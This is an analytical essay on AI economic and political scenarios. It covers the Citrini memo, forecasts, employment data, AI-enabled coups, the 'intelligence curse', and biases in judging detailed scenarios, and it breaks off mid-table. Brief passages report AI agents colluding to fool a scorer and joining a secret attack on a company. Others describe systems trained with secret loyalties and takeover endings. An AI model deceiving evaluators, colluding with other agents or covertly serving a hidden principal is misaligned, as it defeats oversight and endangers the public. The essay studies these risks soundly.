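Falling sales usually make companies invest less, which would slow the cycle down. In Citrini Research's scenario, companies keep investing in AI because they pay for it with money they used to spend on wages. In its example, a firm that spent $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by $15 million.

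The memo's best-known phrase is "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy, because machines don't buy anything. For example, a cluster of computer chips in North Dakota might do the work of 10,000 people in Manhattan without spending money at the businesses there.

The fall in the labour share would be easier to offset than the memo suggests. If output grew by 2% a year from 2024 to 2028, total pay would fall by about 11%, and transferring roughly a tenth of all other income to workers would make up the loss. The government in the memo's scenario never agrees to transfer close to that much, so the crisis depends on political failure as well as technology.

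### The fall in share prices

The memo came out on a Sunday, and on Monday, 23 February, the S&P 500 fell by 1.0% and the Dow Jones index by 1.7%. investingLive (2026) lists much larger falls for companies named in the memo: 7.2% for American Express, 6.6% for DoorDash, 5.7% for Mastercard and 4.6% for Visa. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributes the Dow's fall to the memo, though it also mentions tariffs.

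Investors had several other reasons to sell that day. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) lists President Trump's threat to raise global tariffs to 15%, tensions with Iran, and new coding tools from Anthropic, after which IBM's shares fell by 13.1%. Tariffs don't explain well why card companies and a food delivery app did so much worse than the market, so the memo probably had some effect. But Macy's and United Airlines, which the memo didn't mention, also lost more than 5%, and no one can say how much of the day's fall the memo caused.

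In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the market's reaction to the memo with the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners took for news. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, was apparently surprised by the reaction. GMT8 Press's *The founder of Citrini expressed shock over its AI prediction* (2026) reports him saying he would never have released the memo for free if he had known it could move the market.

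### Would the economy run out of customers?

Many economists rejected the memo's reasoning. In *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*, Cingari (2026) sums up their argument that productivity booms have historically fuelled growth rather than ended it. The most detailed reply came from the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026), which objected that ghost GDP breaks the rules of national accounting. Measured output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise too, so output can't keep growing while total demand collapses.

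This is right, and it rules out ghost GDP as a lasting condition, but a slump is still possible because output can fall along with demand. The economy in Citrini's scenario goes into recession in 2027, which is quite possible but hard to reconcile with the memo's later claim that "the output is still there."

Machines don't buy goods, but the income they generate goes to owners who can spend or invest it. In the earlier example, workers lose 20 units of income and owners gain 120. For all 200 units of output to be sold without help from the government or foreign customers, the owners would have to spend or invest the whole 120. Citadel Securities concedes that people spend less out of capital income than out of wages, but expects investment and taxes to make up the difference. Demand would stay low only if good investments ran out and governments persistently failed to redistribute. Wealthy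 owners could probably find uses for the money over decades, but it is less clear that they could do so in two years while lenders were calling in loans.

Another objection is that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more chips and electricity than AI uses now, which would push up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. *The Economics of Intelligence* (Flight, 2026), written for Citadel Securities in April, argues that the need for computing power rises with the square of a task's complexity. In Citrini's memo, an agent does the work of the $180,000-a-year product manager for $200 a month, so it would have to become 75 times as expensive before the manager was cheaper. The objection is therefore strong only if the agent needs much more computing power than $200 a month buys, as it may well for a job that complex.

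The historical objection is that people have always found new work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, cites a strategist's example of farming, which once employed 30–40% of workers and now employs 2–5%. He adds that cheaper goods let wages buy more, and that people often pay for trust or companionship as well as efficiency. The memo anticipates the farming argument, noting that every earlier new job needed a person to do it, whereas AI keeps getting better at the work displaced workers might turn to.

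Korinek and Suh's division of work into tasks supports Citrini here. They argue that new jobs mostly combine old tasks in new ways. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what you want, drafting, reading and judging, all of which people did before such systems existed. If machines can already do each of these tasks, they can do the new job as soon as it appears. The farming example is good evidence of what happens while some tasks still need people, but it can't show whether some always will.

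Citadel Securities ends by listing what a lasting slump would require: much faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no government response, hardly any new investment, and unlimited growth in computing power. Shell's "three-miracles" scenario uses the same device. The list makes Citrini's story look very unlikely, but a severe recession can start with far less. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009 without machines replacing most workers. The conditions are therefore a better argument against permanent collapse than against a recession lasting a few years.

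In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, Bloch rewrote Citrini's scenario. He kept the premise that AI would continue to improve but changed the assumptions about how workers, consumers and markets respond to falling prices, and reached the opposite conclusion.

### What economists expect

Estimates of how much AI will raise growth vary widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from its workers and capital. That amounts to a gain of about 0.7% over ten years. He reasoned that most of the tasks then exposed to AI were either of low value or ones AI could not yet do reliably. His estimate therefore covers near-term adoption of AI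 as it was in 2024, and is little guide to the effects of AI that can do most jobs. The OECD estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in highly exposed countries. Other researchers take seriously the possibility of growth far above historical rates.

Karger and colleagues then asked five groups for their own forecasts: economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, the general public, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030:

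- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** It can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- **Rapid:** It surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, but not how widely people use it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the survey, reports in a summary with the same title that economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%.

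Taking all scenarios into account, the typical respondent in each group expected economic growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the usual official forecasts. In the rapid scenario, economists expected 3.5%. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth by 2050, and the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62% to 55%. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

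These are large changes, but they are far from the collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, whereas at 18% it doubles in just over four. Part of the difference is that companies in the model adopt new AI capabilities at once, while real companies may take many years. The model also reaches full automation, whereas the survey's rapid scenario covers only most tasks. Economists may be right to expect delays, but they have no historical example of machines that outperform people at most things, and their forecasts for the rapid scenario vary widely.

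Karger and colleagues also found that, when forecasting 2050, the experts disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve. Even if the experts knew exactly what AI will be able to do in 2030, they would still disagree about jobs and growth.

Among economists, 72% favoured retraining for workers, 37% a universal basic income and 14% a job guarantee. In the rapid scenario, they expected retraining to add about 2.8 million people to the labour force, just over a quarter of the number of jobs they expected AI to eliminate. The general public supported both retraining and the broader measures.

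### What the employment data can test

In early 2026 the American labour market showed no sign of Citrini's spiral. Citadel Securities reported an unemployment rate of 4.28% and an 11% rise over a year in job advertisements for software engineers. The share of people who use AI every day at work was stable in survey data from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis.

Data on young workers are more worrying. "Canaries", a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. Karger and colleagues cite a Danish study that found a similar decline among the young but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI, so something else, such as weaker demand, may have caused part of the decline. Other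 research they cite finds that the overall mix of occupations has hardly changed, and that wages in the most exposed sectors have not fallen even though employment there has lagged.

The rise in job advertisements is compatible with the fall in employment among the young, though the blogger Haldar found the combination confusing. An advertisement shows that a company wants to hire someone, perhaps an experienced engineer, while the employment figures count people who have jobs. A company that wants fewer beginners and more senior staff would produce both results, and wages in the exposed occupations would rise, as they did in the American study.

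Data like these can be used to test the scenarios' claims about how quickly people adopt AI and who loses work first. The stable figures for daily use are evidence against Citrini's timetable, but they may miss some of the change because a programmer who directs 20 agents still counts as one user. The memo also includes checkable figures, such as fewer than 5.5 million American job openings in October 2026. A falling labour share would be another early sign, especially if total pay fell with it.

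Wages are a much less useful warning. In the table of automated tasks above, the wage is the same whether machines can do 50% or 60% of tasks, but at 60% it is about to fall. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise at first, much as they do under business as usual. Several more years of good wages would therefore be consistent with either scenario. We would learn whether any work still needs people only once machines could do nearly everything, and employment figures can't show in advance whether a government would tax capital income to replace lost wages.

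## Who holds power in these scenarios, and who is left out?

Even if a government taxes the owners of AI and pays everyone a good income, people might have no influence over how much they receive, what the machines do or who runs the country.

Oil states show how little a country's wealth alone determines how its people live. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, infant deaths fell from 263 to only 109. Even in Oman, the sultan made the decisions. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers want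 above all to stay in power, and that their spending on the public reflects the threats they see to their rule.

AI could change how much rulers have to fear from the public. It could let a small group seize power, leave governments with no need for their citizens, or influence what citizens want.

### Coups that need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could help a handful of people take over a country. Their argument is roughly this:

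1. Anyone who wants to seize and keep power needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials.
2. Those people can refuse.
3. AI systems could do most of their work.
4. AI systems will obey whoever controls them.

Soldiers' refusals have mattered in the past. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed after troops failed to storm the Russian parliament building, partly because some of their commanders were unwilling to do it. A force of obedient machines would not have depended on the willingness of such commanders.

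Davidson describes three routes to power in Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025). Plotters could turn a country's existing armed forces against its government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The last route needs the least new technology. A president who wants to rig an election today needs officials to alter the voter rolls and police to watch the opposition, and any of them could tell a journalist. If software did both jobs, far fewer people would have to keep the secret.

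Davidson also warns of secret loyalties. During development, someone could train an AI system to serve one person while it behaves normally for everyone else. An army that bought the system might test it and find nothing wrong.

The claim that AI could do soldiers' work is the weakest for now, because holding a city would take a great many robots that nobody has built. The claim that AI would obey is also weaker than it looks, because someone who attempts a coup with misaligned systems might end up losing control of the country to them. Solving alignment would remove that danger but make the systems more useful to plotters, unless developers also train them to refuse illegal orders. Whoever controls the training could undo that safeguard, so outsiders would have to be able to check how the systems were trained.

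### Governments that don't need their citizens

Drago and Laine expect people to lose power even if nobody plots against them. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of countries that have valuable oil or minerals but remain poor. Their argument has four steps:

1. States and companies look after people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power.
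2. AI will do people's work better and more cheaply, so the money will come from AI instead.
3. Schools, good wages and welfare will then bring no return, and states and companies will stop paying for them.
4. People without money or useful work will have little power to object.

They expect companies to replace staff with AI, starting with the most junior. In their example, set in 2030, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms first stop hiring beginners, then dismiss the existing ones, using a recession as the reason, and later replace managers too. Firms that don't replace staff lose business to competitors.

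People often reply that some jobs will survive because customers want a human; parents, for example, may insist on human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that a state that gains nothing from educated workers has no reason to fund schools. They also think the curse would be worse than its oil version, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people for its army and civil service.

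This argument overlaps with gradual disempowerment, but it adds a measure that anyone can check, which is where governments get their revenue. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country. By Drago and Laine's figures, Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, Saudi Arabia 75%, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining. They suggest that the intelligence curse is taking hold once other countries' budgets resemble those of these three.

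But Norway and Congo depend on resources to about the same degree, and their people live very differently. The measure can therefore show that a government needs its citizens less, but not how it will respond. Norway was already a democracy with a working civil service when it found oil, which suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a great deal. Drago and Laine's own best case is a richer, more unequal and more static Norway.

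They also overstate their first step. In one chapter they write that powerful actors don't care about people out of the goodness of their hearts, but in another they give three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: moral and political change, greater wealth, and incentives. AI would weaken the incentives, but it would also make help much cheaper to provide.

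Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that assists people instead of replacing them, and to make it available to as many people as possible. Drago may have a commercial interest in this proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) introduces him as a co-founder of Workshop Labs and discusses the company's privacy-preserving approach to AI.

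### Influence over what people choose

Votes and money protect people only if they can decide for themselves how to use them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, thinks AI could take this ability away. His argument, put together from several essays and interviews, goes like this:

1. People run their societies through language and trust.
2. AI can use language as well as people can, and can form a personal relationship with each of millions of users.
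3. People already trust algorithms with things they once left to other people, such as choosing their news.
4. AI will build financial and political systems too complicated for anyone to understand.

People could keep every formal power and still decide very little. In Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, Harari gives the example of soldiers who still pull the trigger while AI increasingly selects the targets. In the Hindustan Times' *Yuval Noah Harari on the economic and political perils of AI*, he says that the financial system controls the lives of cows and chickens that have no idea it exists, and that people may be in the same position in ten years.

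In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, Harari contrasted the danger he sees in AI with the older fear of machines that kill or enslave people by physical means. His version is compatible with great prosperity. According to the Romanian article *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură*, he fears a future in which cities function, businesses thrive and daily life looks normal, but nobody understands the systems that run it. In November 2026, Microsoft's magazine published a conversation between Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the company's AI division, titled *On the Eve of Abundance*.

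Harari expects persuasion to come from a trusted companion more than from propaganda. LiFO's *Ο Γιουβάλ Νώε Χαράρι προειδοποιεί* summarises his reasoning: a friend persuades more easily than an advertisement, and a system that learns someone's weaknesses over months of conversation can manipulate that person in a way that feels like concern. This is plausible but hard to measure. In his 2023 essay, which Econlib quotes, he asked readers to imagine how mass-produced political content might affect the 2024 American presidential race, but nobody can easily separate that effect from everything else that moves votes.

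In Infobae's *Yuval Noah Harari advirtió que la IA será cada vez más capaz* (2026), the editor of The Economist asks Harari whether a financial system that people can't understand would be so different from today's. He replies that some people still understand at least part of today's system. That difference is real but smaller than the comparison with cows suggests.

It is also unclear whose influence Harari fears. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he insists that AI systems are agents, not tools, because they make decisions by themselves. But Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) introduces an interview in which he argues that people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. If the danger is a company that uses chatbots to sell things or win elections, lawmakers can regulate it, but the company may not control systems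 that have aims of their own.

In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), Rehak, a researcher at the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, takes the opposite view on agency. He argues that AI systems are complex tools whose purposes come from outside, so talk of machines that "decide" draws attention away from the organisations that build and use them. He also claims that these systems cannot manipulate anyone strategically, which is hard to maintain after OpenAI's agents worked together for days to fool a scorer. But he is right that responsibility lies with the organisations, since OpenAI chose the test, the reward and the safeguards.

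### Competition, open models, votes and redistribution

Competition between AI companies is a good defence against some kinds of concentrated power. A company can't charge what it likes if five others sell something comparable, and a private army is less frightening if the state has equally good machines. But competition makes the intelligence curse worse, because it is why firms can't afford to keep their staff. It may also do little against manipulation. Harari thinks social media companies damaged public debate because their algorithms promoted whatever held attention best, which turned out to be anger and fear. Rivals that compete for the same attention have the same reason to provoke those feelings.

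Open models, which anyone can download and run, would spread the technology further. Rehak doubts that this amounts to "democratization". He argues that when companies use the word, they mean that many businesses may use a system, not that the public helps to control it. Building a large model takes data, computing power and a great deal of human labour, and developers must repeat the work as the model ages. He compares large AI systems to nuclear power, which only powerful organisations can run. But he underrates the advantage that nobody can take back a model people have already downloaded, whereas the owner of a rented model can cut off a customer. A clerk with a free model would still need a computer powerful enough to run it and a way to earn money with it.

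Voters can object to all of this while elections still work. People who lose their jobs can still vote, and if most voters are out of work, a party that ignores them should lose. This is the best reply to Drago and Laine, who count voting among the reasons governments care about people but say much more about taxes. It is a weaker reply to Davidson, because an election result has no effect unless officials and soldiers enforce it. It doesn't answer Harari, who worries about how voters make up their minds.

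Redistribution could replace lost wages, but its form affects who has power. In the earlier example, a 12.5% tax on the owners' income made up the workers' loss. A public fund that owned an eighth of the capital would bring in the same amount. A new government could end the tax payments in its next budget, but to end the fund's income it would have to seize or sell property. The fund could also vote at shareholder meetings, though if its managers voted as the government told them, the government would gain power and the workers would gain only income.

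### Who is missing?

Legislatures and courts rarely change the course of events in AI scenarios. Writers sometimes have a good reason for this, as the British officials did when they wanted to test policies. But readers can take such a story as evidence that these institutions will not act. In the office example, parliament could require human review of insurance claims, and a court could stop a firm from dismissing a whole department without consulting it. Speed is a difficulty, since a court case may take years and the decisive events of *AI 2027* take months. A writer who leaves the courts out for that reason should say so, because readers might then ask how to make courts faster.

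Trade unions are missing even more often, although they could affect the outcome early on. While employers still need its members, a union can bargain over notice periods, working hours and who checks the software's decisions.

Poorer countries have little influence in most of these stories, and they may be hurt the most. If AI replaces call-centre workers in a country with no AI companies, the country loses their wages, and the profits go abroad, where its government can't tax them. Drago and Laine add that rich countries may admit fewer immigrants, because the main incentive to admit them is the work they do. Rehak points out that people in poorer countries already help to build AI, since companies outsource to them much of the work of rating and correcting its answers.

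Most of the best-known scenarios come from Europe and North America. *Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, covers how different cultures picture intelligent machines. The hero of Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, a Japanese comic that began in the 1950s, is a robot boy who protects people. One comic can't represent a whole country's attitude to robots, but a writer who starts from it might ask what people and machines owe each other before asking which is in command.

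Middling outcomes get little attention because they make dull stories. Rehak expects such an outcome for work, in which jobs mostly change gradually, a few become very well paid, and most get worse and less secure. Unemployment might hardly rise, so neither the abundance story nor the slump story would fit. But he was writing about weaker systems than today's and gives little reason to think the same would hold for AI that can do most jobs.

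### What does the Citrini scenario take for granted?

For every story about AI, Rehak asks what it assumes, whether research supports it, and what political consequences follow. On unemployment, he mainly objects that people talk as if AI takes jobs away, when managers decide to cut them under laws that politicians can change. He adds that fear of mass unemployment benefits employers, because frightened workers accept lower pay.

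The chain of events in the Citrini scenario depends on at least three things besides AI: employers can dismiss people quickly, dismissed people lose most of their income, and employers put the savings into more AI instead of shorter hours for the same pay.

None of these has to be true. In Germany's short-time work scheme, firms with too little work can cut hours instead of staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Citrini's product manager loses 75% of her $180,000 salary. If her employer halved her hours and the state replaced 60% of the pay she lost, she would have $144,000 ($90,000 in wages and $54,000 from the state), a loss of 20%. She would probably keep paying her mortgage, so lenders would face much less risk.

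The calculation supports Rehak's point that law and policy can decide how much harm the same technology does. But there is a limit to how far managers can be blamed, because a firm that kept its staff on full pay while its rivals automated might go bankrupt. The legislature is better placed to act, since it can bind all the firms. Short-time work also suits a temporary slump. If AI can do the job permanently, the state has to go on paying, and it matters again who owns the profits.

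### The same questions for six scenarios

The table compares six scenarios, using Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* as the abundance essay. The last column lists people and institutions that are missing or have little influence on the outcome.

| Scenario | Who controls the systems? | Who owns them? | What do workers live on? | How do governments respond? | Who is absent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
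| *The Terminator* | Skynet | The American military, until the war | Whatever survivors can find | They trust Skynet with their weapons | Legislatures, courts |
| *The Gentle Singularity* | People, if developers solve alignment | Companies at first; Altman wants wide access | New kinds of work and much cheaper goods | They hardly appear | Unions, courts, poorer countries |
| *AI 2027* | Misaligned AI, or a small committee | OpenBrain, and a Chinese national project | Nearly everyone dies, or people share in great wealth | They race, or slow down to make AI safer | Unions, courts, most countries |
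| Gradual disempowerment | People in name, AI more and more in practice | Companies and states | Whatever institutions still provide | They come to depend on AI instead of citizens | Organised opposition |
| Citrini | Company managers | AI companies and their investors | Worse jobs, savings and debt | They argue and do too little | Unions, a legislature that acts in time |
| *AI as Normal Technology* | People, through audits, security and law | Mostly companies, under regulation | Wages, increasingly for supervising AI | They regulate and prepare for failures | People who can't get supervising work |

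Changing who holds power in a scenario, or how they use it, is often enough to change the ending. If a few companies keep the best systems in *The Gentle Singularity*, goods may still become cheap, but people depend on those companies to get them. If the government in Citrini's scenario replaces lost wages in the first year, the slump becomes a difficult adjustment. If the committee in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* answers to an elected legislature that can remove its members, people have both wealth and a say. If the companies in *AI as Normal Technology* can refuse audits, its calm future loses the main safeguard that keeps people in control.

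Changing who owns the systems doesn't always help, however. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI would kill people just as easily if the public owned all of OpenBrain. Ownership, wages and government policy can determine the ending only while someone can still make the machines do what the owners or the law require. Keeping that control doesn't determine what kind of government people live under, because a perfectly obedient AI is compatible with any kind, from a democracy to a dictatorship that no longer needs soldiers.

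## Why can a detailed story seem more likely than it is?

Changing one assumption can change how a scenario ends. Each added assumption makes the scenario less probable, because one more thing has to turn out as the writer describes. Yet readers often find a story more convincing when it has more detail, so they may judge a detailed AI scenario to be more likely than a simpler one that is more probable.

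### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule of probability says that two things together can never be more probable than either of them alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For example, an insurer might dismiss its clerks by 2030, and it might do so because a competitor has bought a better AI system. The second possibility can't be more probable than the first, because an insurer that dismisses its clerks for this reason has still dismissed its clerks.

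The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. If a story has eight steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, even though every step looks likely.

| Chance of each step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
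| 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 80% | 41% | 17% | 3% |

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow the rule that adding an event to a prediction cannot make it more likely. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

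Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, but 3.1% to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

Since different people answered each version, nobody contradicted themselves, and the results don't show which group was further from the truth. The analysts who saw the shorter question may not have thought of Poland. If so, the detail reminded the other group of a real way relations could break down. But anyone who gives the invasion and suspension together a 0.47% chance has to give the suspension at least a 0.47% chance.

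In a more famous experiment, individuals broke the rule. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. But when the researchers changed the wording to a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller more probable.

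Details are especially persuasive when they seem to explain the outcome. In a question about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's age with an unrelated man's heart attack, only 29% made the mistake. Writers of AI scenarios routinely supply causes, and their readers expect them to. A story in which a company skips its safety tests because a Chinese rival is two months behind sounds more believable than one that gives no reason for skipping them.

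Counting helps people avoid the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had them, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the combination. When the question was how many men out of 100 fit each description, only 25% made that mistake. The researchers designed their problems to produce the error, so these figures don't show how often people make it in everyday life. A reader can still use the technique by picturing 100 versions of the next decade, counting those in which AI takes over most office work, and then counting how many among those also have the government replacing the lost wages.

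### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

A story can also make an event seem more likely just by getting people to picture it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine one of the candidates winning. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better season record. Asking students to explain the imagined event, as well as imagine it, made no difference in either experiment. Carroll concluded that people judge an event to be more likely when they can easily bring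 it to mind.

In 1982, Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found a similar effect for events in people's own lives. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, found that people rated pleasant and unpleasant events as more plausible after imagining them repeatedly. Thirty students each imagined 90 encounters with people they knew, some pleasant, some unpleasant and some neutral. The next day they imagined half of these three more times, then imagined all 90 again and rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5. Unpleasant events imagined once that day had an average rating of 2.27, compared with 2.77 for those imagined four times. For pleasant events, the averages were 2.47 and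 2.81. The ratings of neutral events hardly differed.

Plausibility rose most among students who also came to find the events more vivid, detailed and exciting, though this is only a correlation. The experiment was small, and imagining an argument with a friend is very different from imagining the end of the world. But AI scenarios are seldom neutral, and people come across the best-known ones repeatedly in films, news reports and podcasts. If people find bad AI futures easier to picture than good ones, this effect could also make the bad ones seem more likely.

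### What scenario exercises did to experts

Scenario consultants promise that imagining more futures will make planners less overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this claim for his book *Expert Political Judgment*, which reports on almost 20 years of experts' forecasts. He had found that "foxes", who combine many ideas and readily change their minds, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea.

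In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise from the time of Quebec's independence referendum. Experts first estimated how likely Canada was to break up, and their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then divided the possibilities into more specific stories, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. The experts' probabilities for these stories added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%.

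Only one of the stories could come true, so a total above 100% is a mistake regardless of what happened to Canada. As each story became more vivid, the experts raised its probability without lowering the others enough. People who run such exercises often ask participants to adjust their final figures to add up to 100%. But the foxes did not return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. According to Econlib (2006), Tetlock also ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy, and foxes who specialised in the subject did worst. Although dismissing strange possibilities is not a good habit, it protected the hedgehogs in these exercises.

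An official who reads five detailed AI scenarios could make the same mistake and conclude that each is fairly likely. One precaution is to divide 100 points among the five scenarios and "something else" before reading the details, and to take points from one whenever another gains them. Later training for forecasters included this rule. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes training that takes less than an hour a year and teaches forecasters either probabilistic reasoning or how to develop scenarios whose probabilities add up to 100%. Collins calls it a rare case in which training people to overcome their biases improved their decisions.

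Tetlock, too, still saw a use for scenarios. Good Judgment's *A Better Crystal Ball* describes an essay he co-wrote, which proposes imagining a range of futures and then regularly forecasting which one is emerging. Good Judgment has an interest in this proposal because it sells such forecasts. The proposal is still sensible, since writing scenarios helps people find possibilities but is a poor guide to how likely they are.

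### Films as evidence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name "good-story bias" to the tendency to think a future more likely because it would make a good story. A disaster that kills everyone suddenly and without warning makes a poor story, so people may underestimate its likelihood. They may also overestimate the likelihood of a long war between humans and robots, which makes a better story because the heroes can fight back.

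Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against a related mistake, generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating events in a story as if they had happened. The resistance nearly wins in *The Terminator*, but that isn't evidence that people could win such a war. Nor does *Star Trek* show that people would keep working to better themselves if they didn't need money. The records of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face are a different kind of evidence, because nobody chose the agents' actions to suit a plot.

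A claim about AI does not become less likely because it resembles *The Terminator*. Screenwriters choose plots because they are exciting, and an exciting plot can be true or false. About 700 AI agents did join a secret attack on another company, though it sounds like science fiction. Someone who believes in an AI takeover only because of films has no good reason for the belief, but others may have better reasons.

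### Many routes to the same outcome

People who have learned to distrust detailed stories can make the opposite mistake. They show that one story is very unlikely and conclude that its outcome is unlikely too, although the same outcome could happen in many other ways.

Suppose any of ten independent events would cause an outcome, and each has a 5% chance of happening. The chance that none happens is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. Someone who considered a story about each event separately could correctly call every story improbable and still badly underestimate the chance of the outcome.

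Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge by scenarios think an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, is more likely than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A clerk who wonders whether she will still have her job in ten years can easily picture herself at her desk. To judge the chance that she won't have the job, she has to think of AI, a merger, a recession, a move abroad and much else.

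The dispute over how AI could kill everyone has the same structure. In the example with ten routes, ruling out one of them, such as an engineered disease, would only reduce the total from 40% to 37%. But if each route had a 0.1% chance, the total would be about 1%, so someone who lists ten ways for AI to take over still has to argue that at least some of them are reasonably likely.

### Steps and routes with a common cause

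All these calculations change if the events depend on one another. Multiplying eight chances of 80% is correct if each 80% assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But people often estimate each step separately, and then multiplying is correct only if the steps are independent.

In AI scenarios the steps often have a common cause, such as fast technical progress. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of eight steps has a 95% chance of happening if progress is fast and 65% if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall. But the whole story has a 66% chance if progress is fast and 3% if it is slow, which averages about 35%, twice the original 17%.

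Common causes have the opposite effect on a list of routes, lowering the chance that at least one occurs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that methods for aligning AI fail badly. If they do, each of ten routes to disaster independently has a 50% chance, and if they don't, none can happen. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one occurs is just under 10%, compared with about 40% if the routes had no common cause.

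Sceptics can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Someone who splits their journey to work into 20 steps and gives each an 80% chance would conclude that they have about a 1% chance of getting there. But most of the steps are much more reliable than that, and a person who misses one bus can take the next. Similarly, an AI system, a company or a government may have another way to achieve something if its first attempt fails.

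### A dated storyline and an abundance story

The race ending of *AI 2027* is a good test because it has many details. The probability of that exact story depends on them, but some kind of takeover could happen without many of them.

| Detail | Does a takeover depend on it? |
|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough to seize power | Yes |
| It does so in 2027 | No, it could happen much later |
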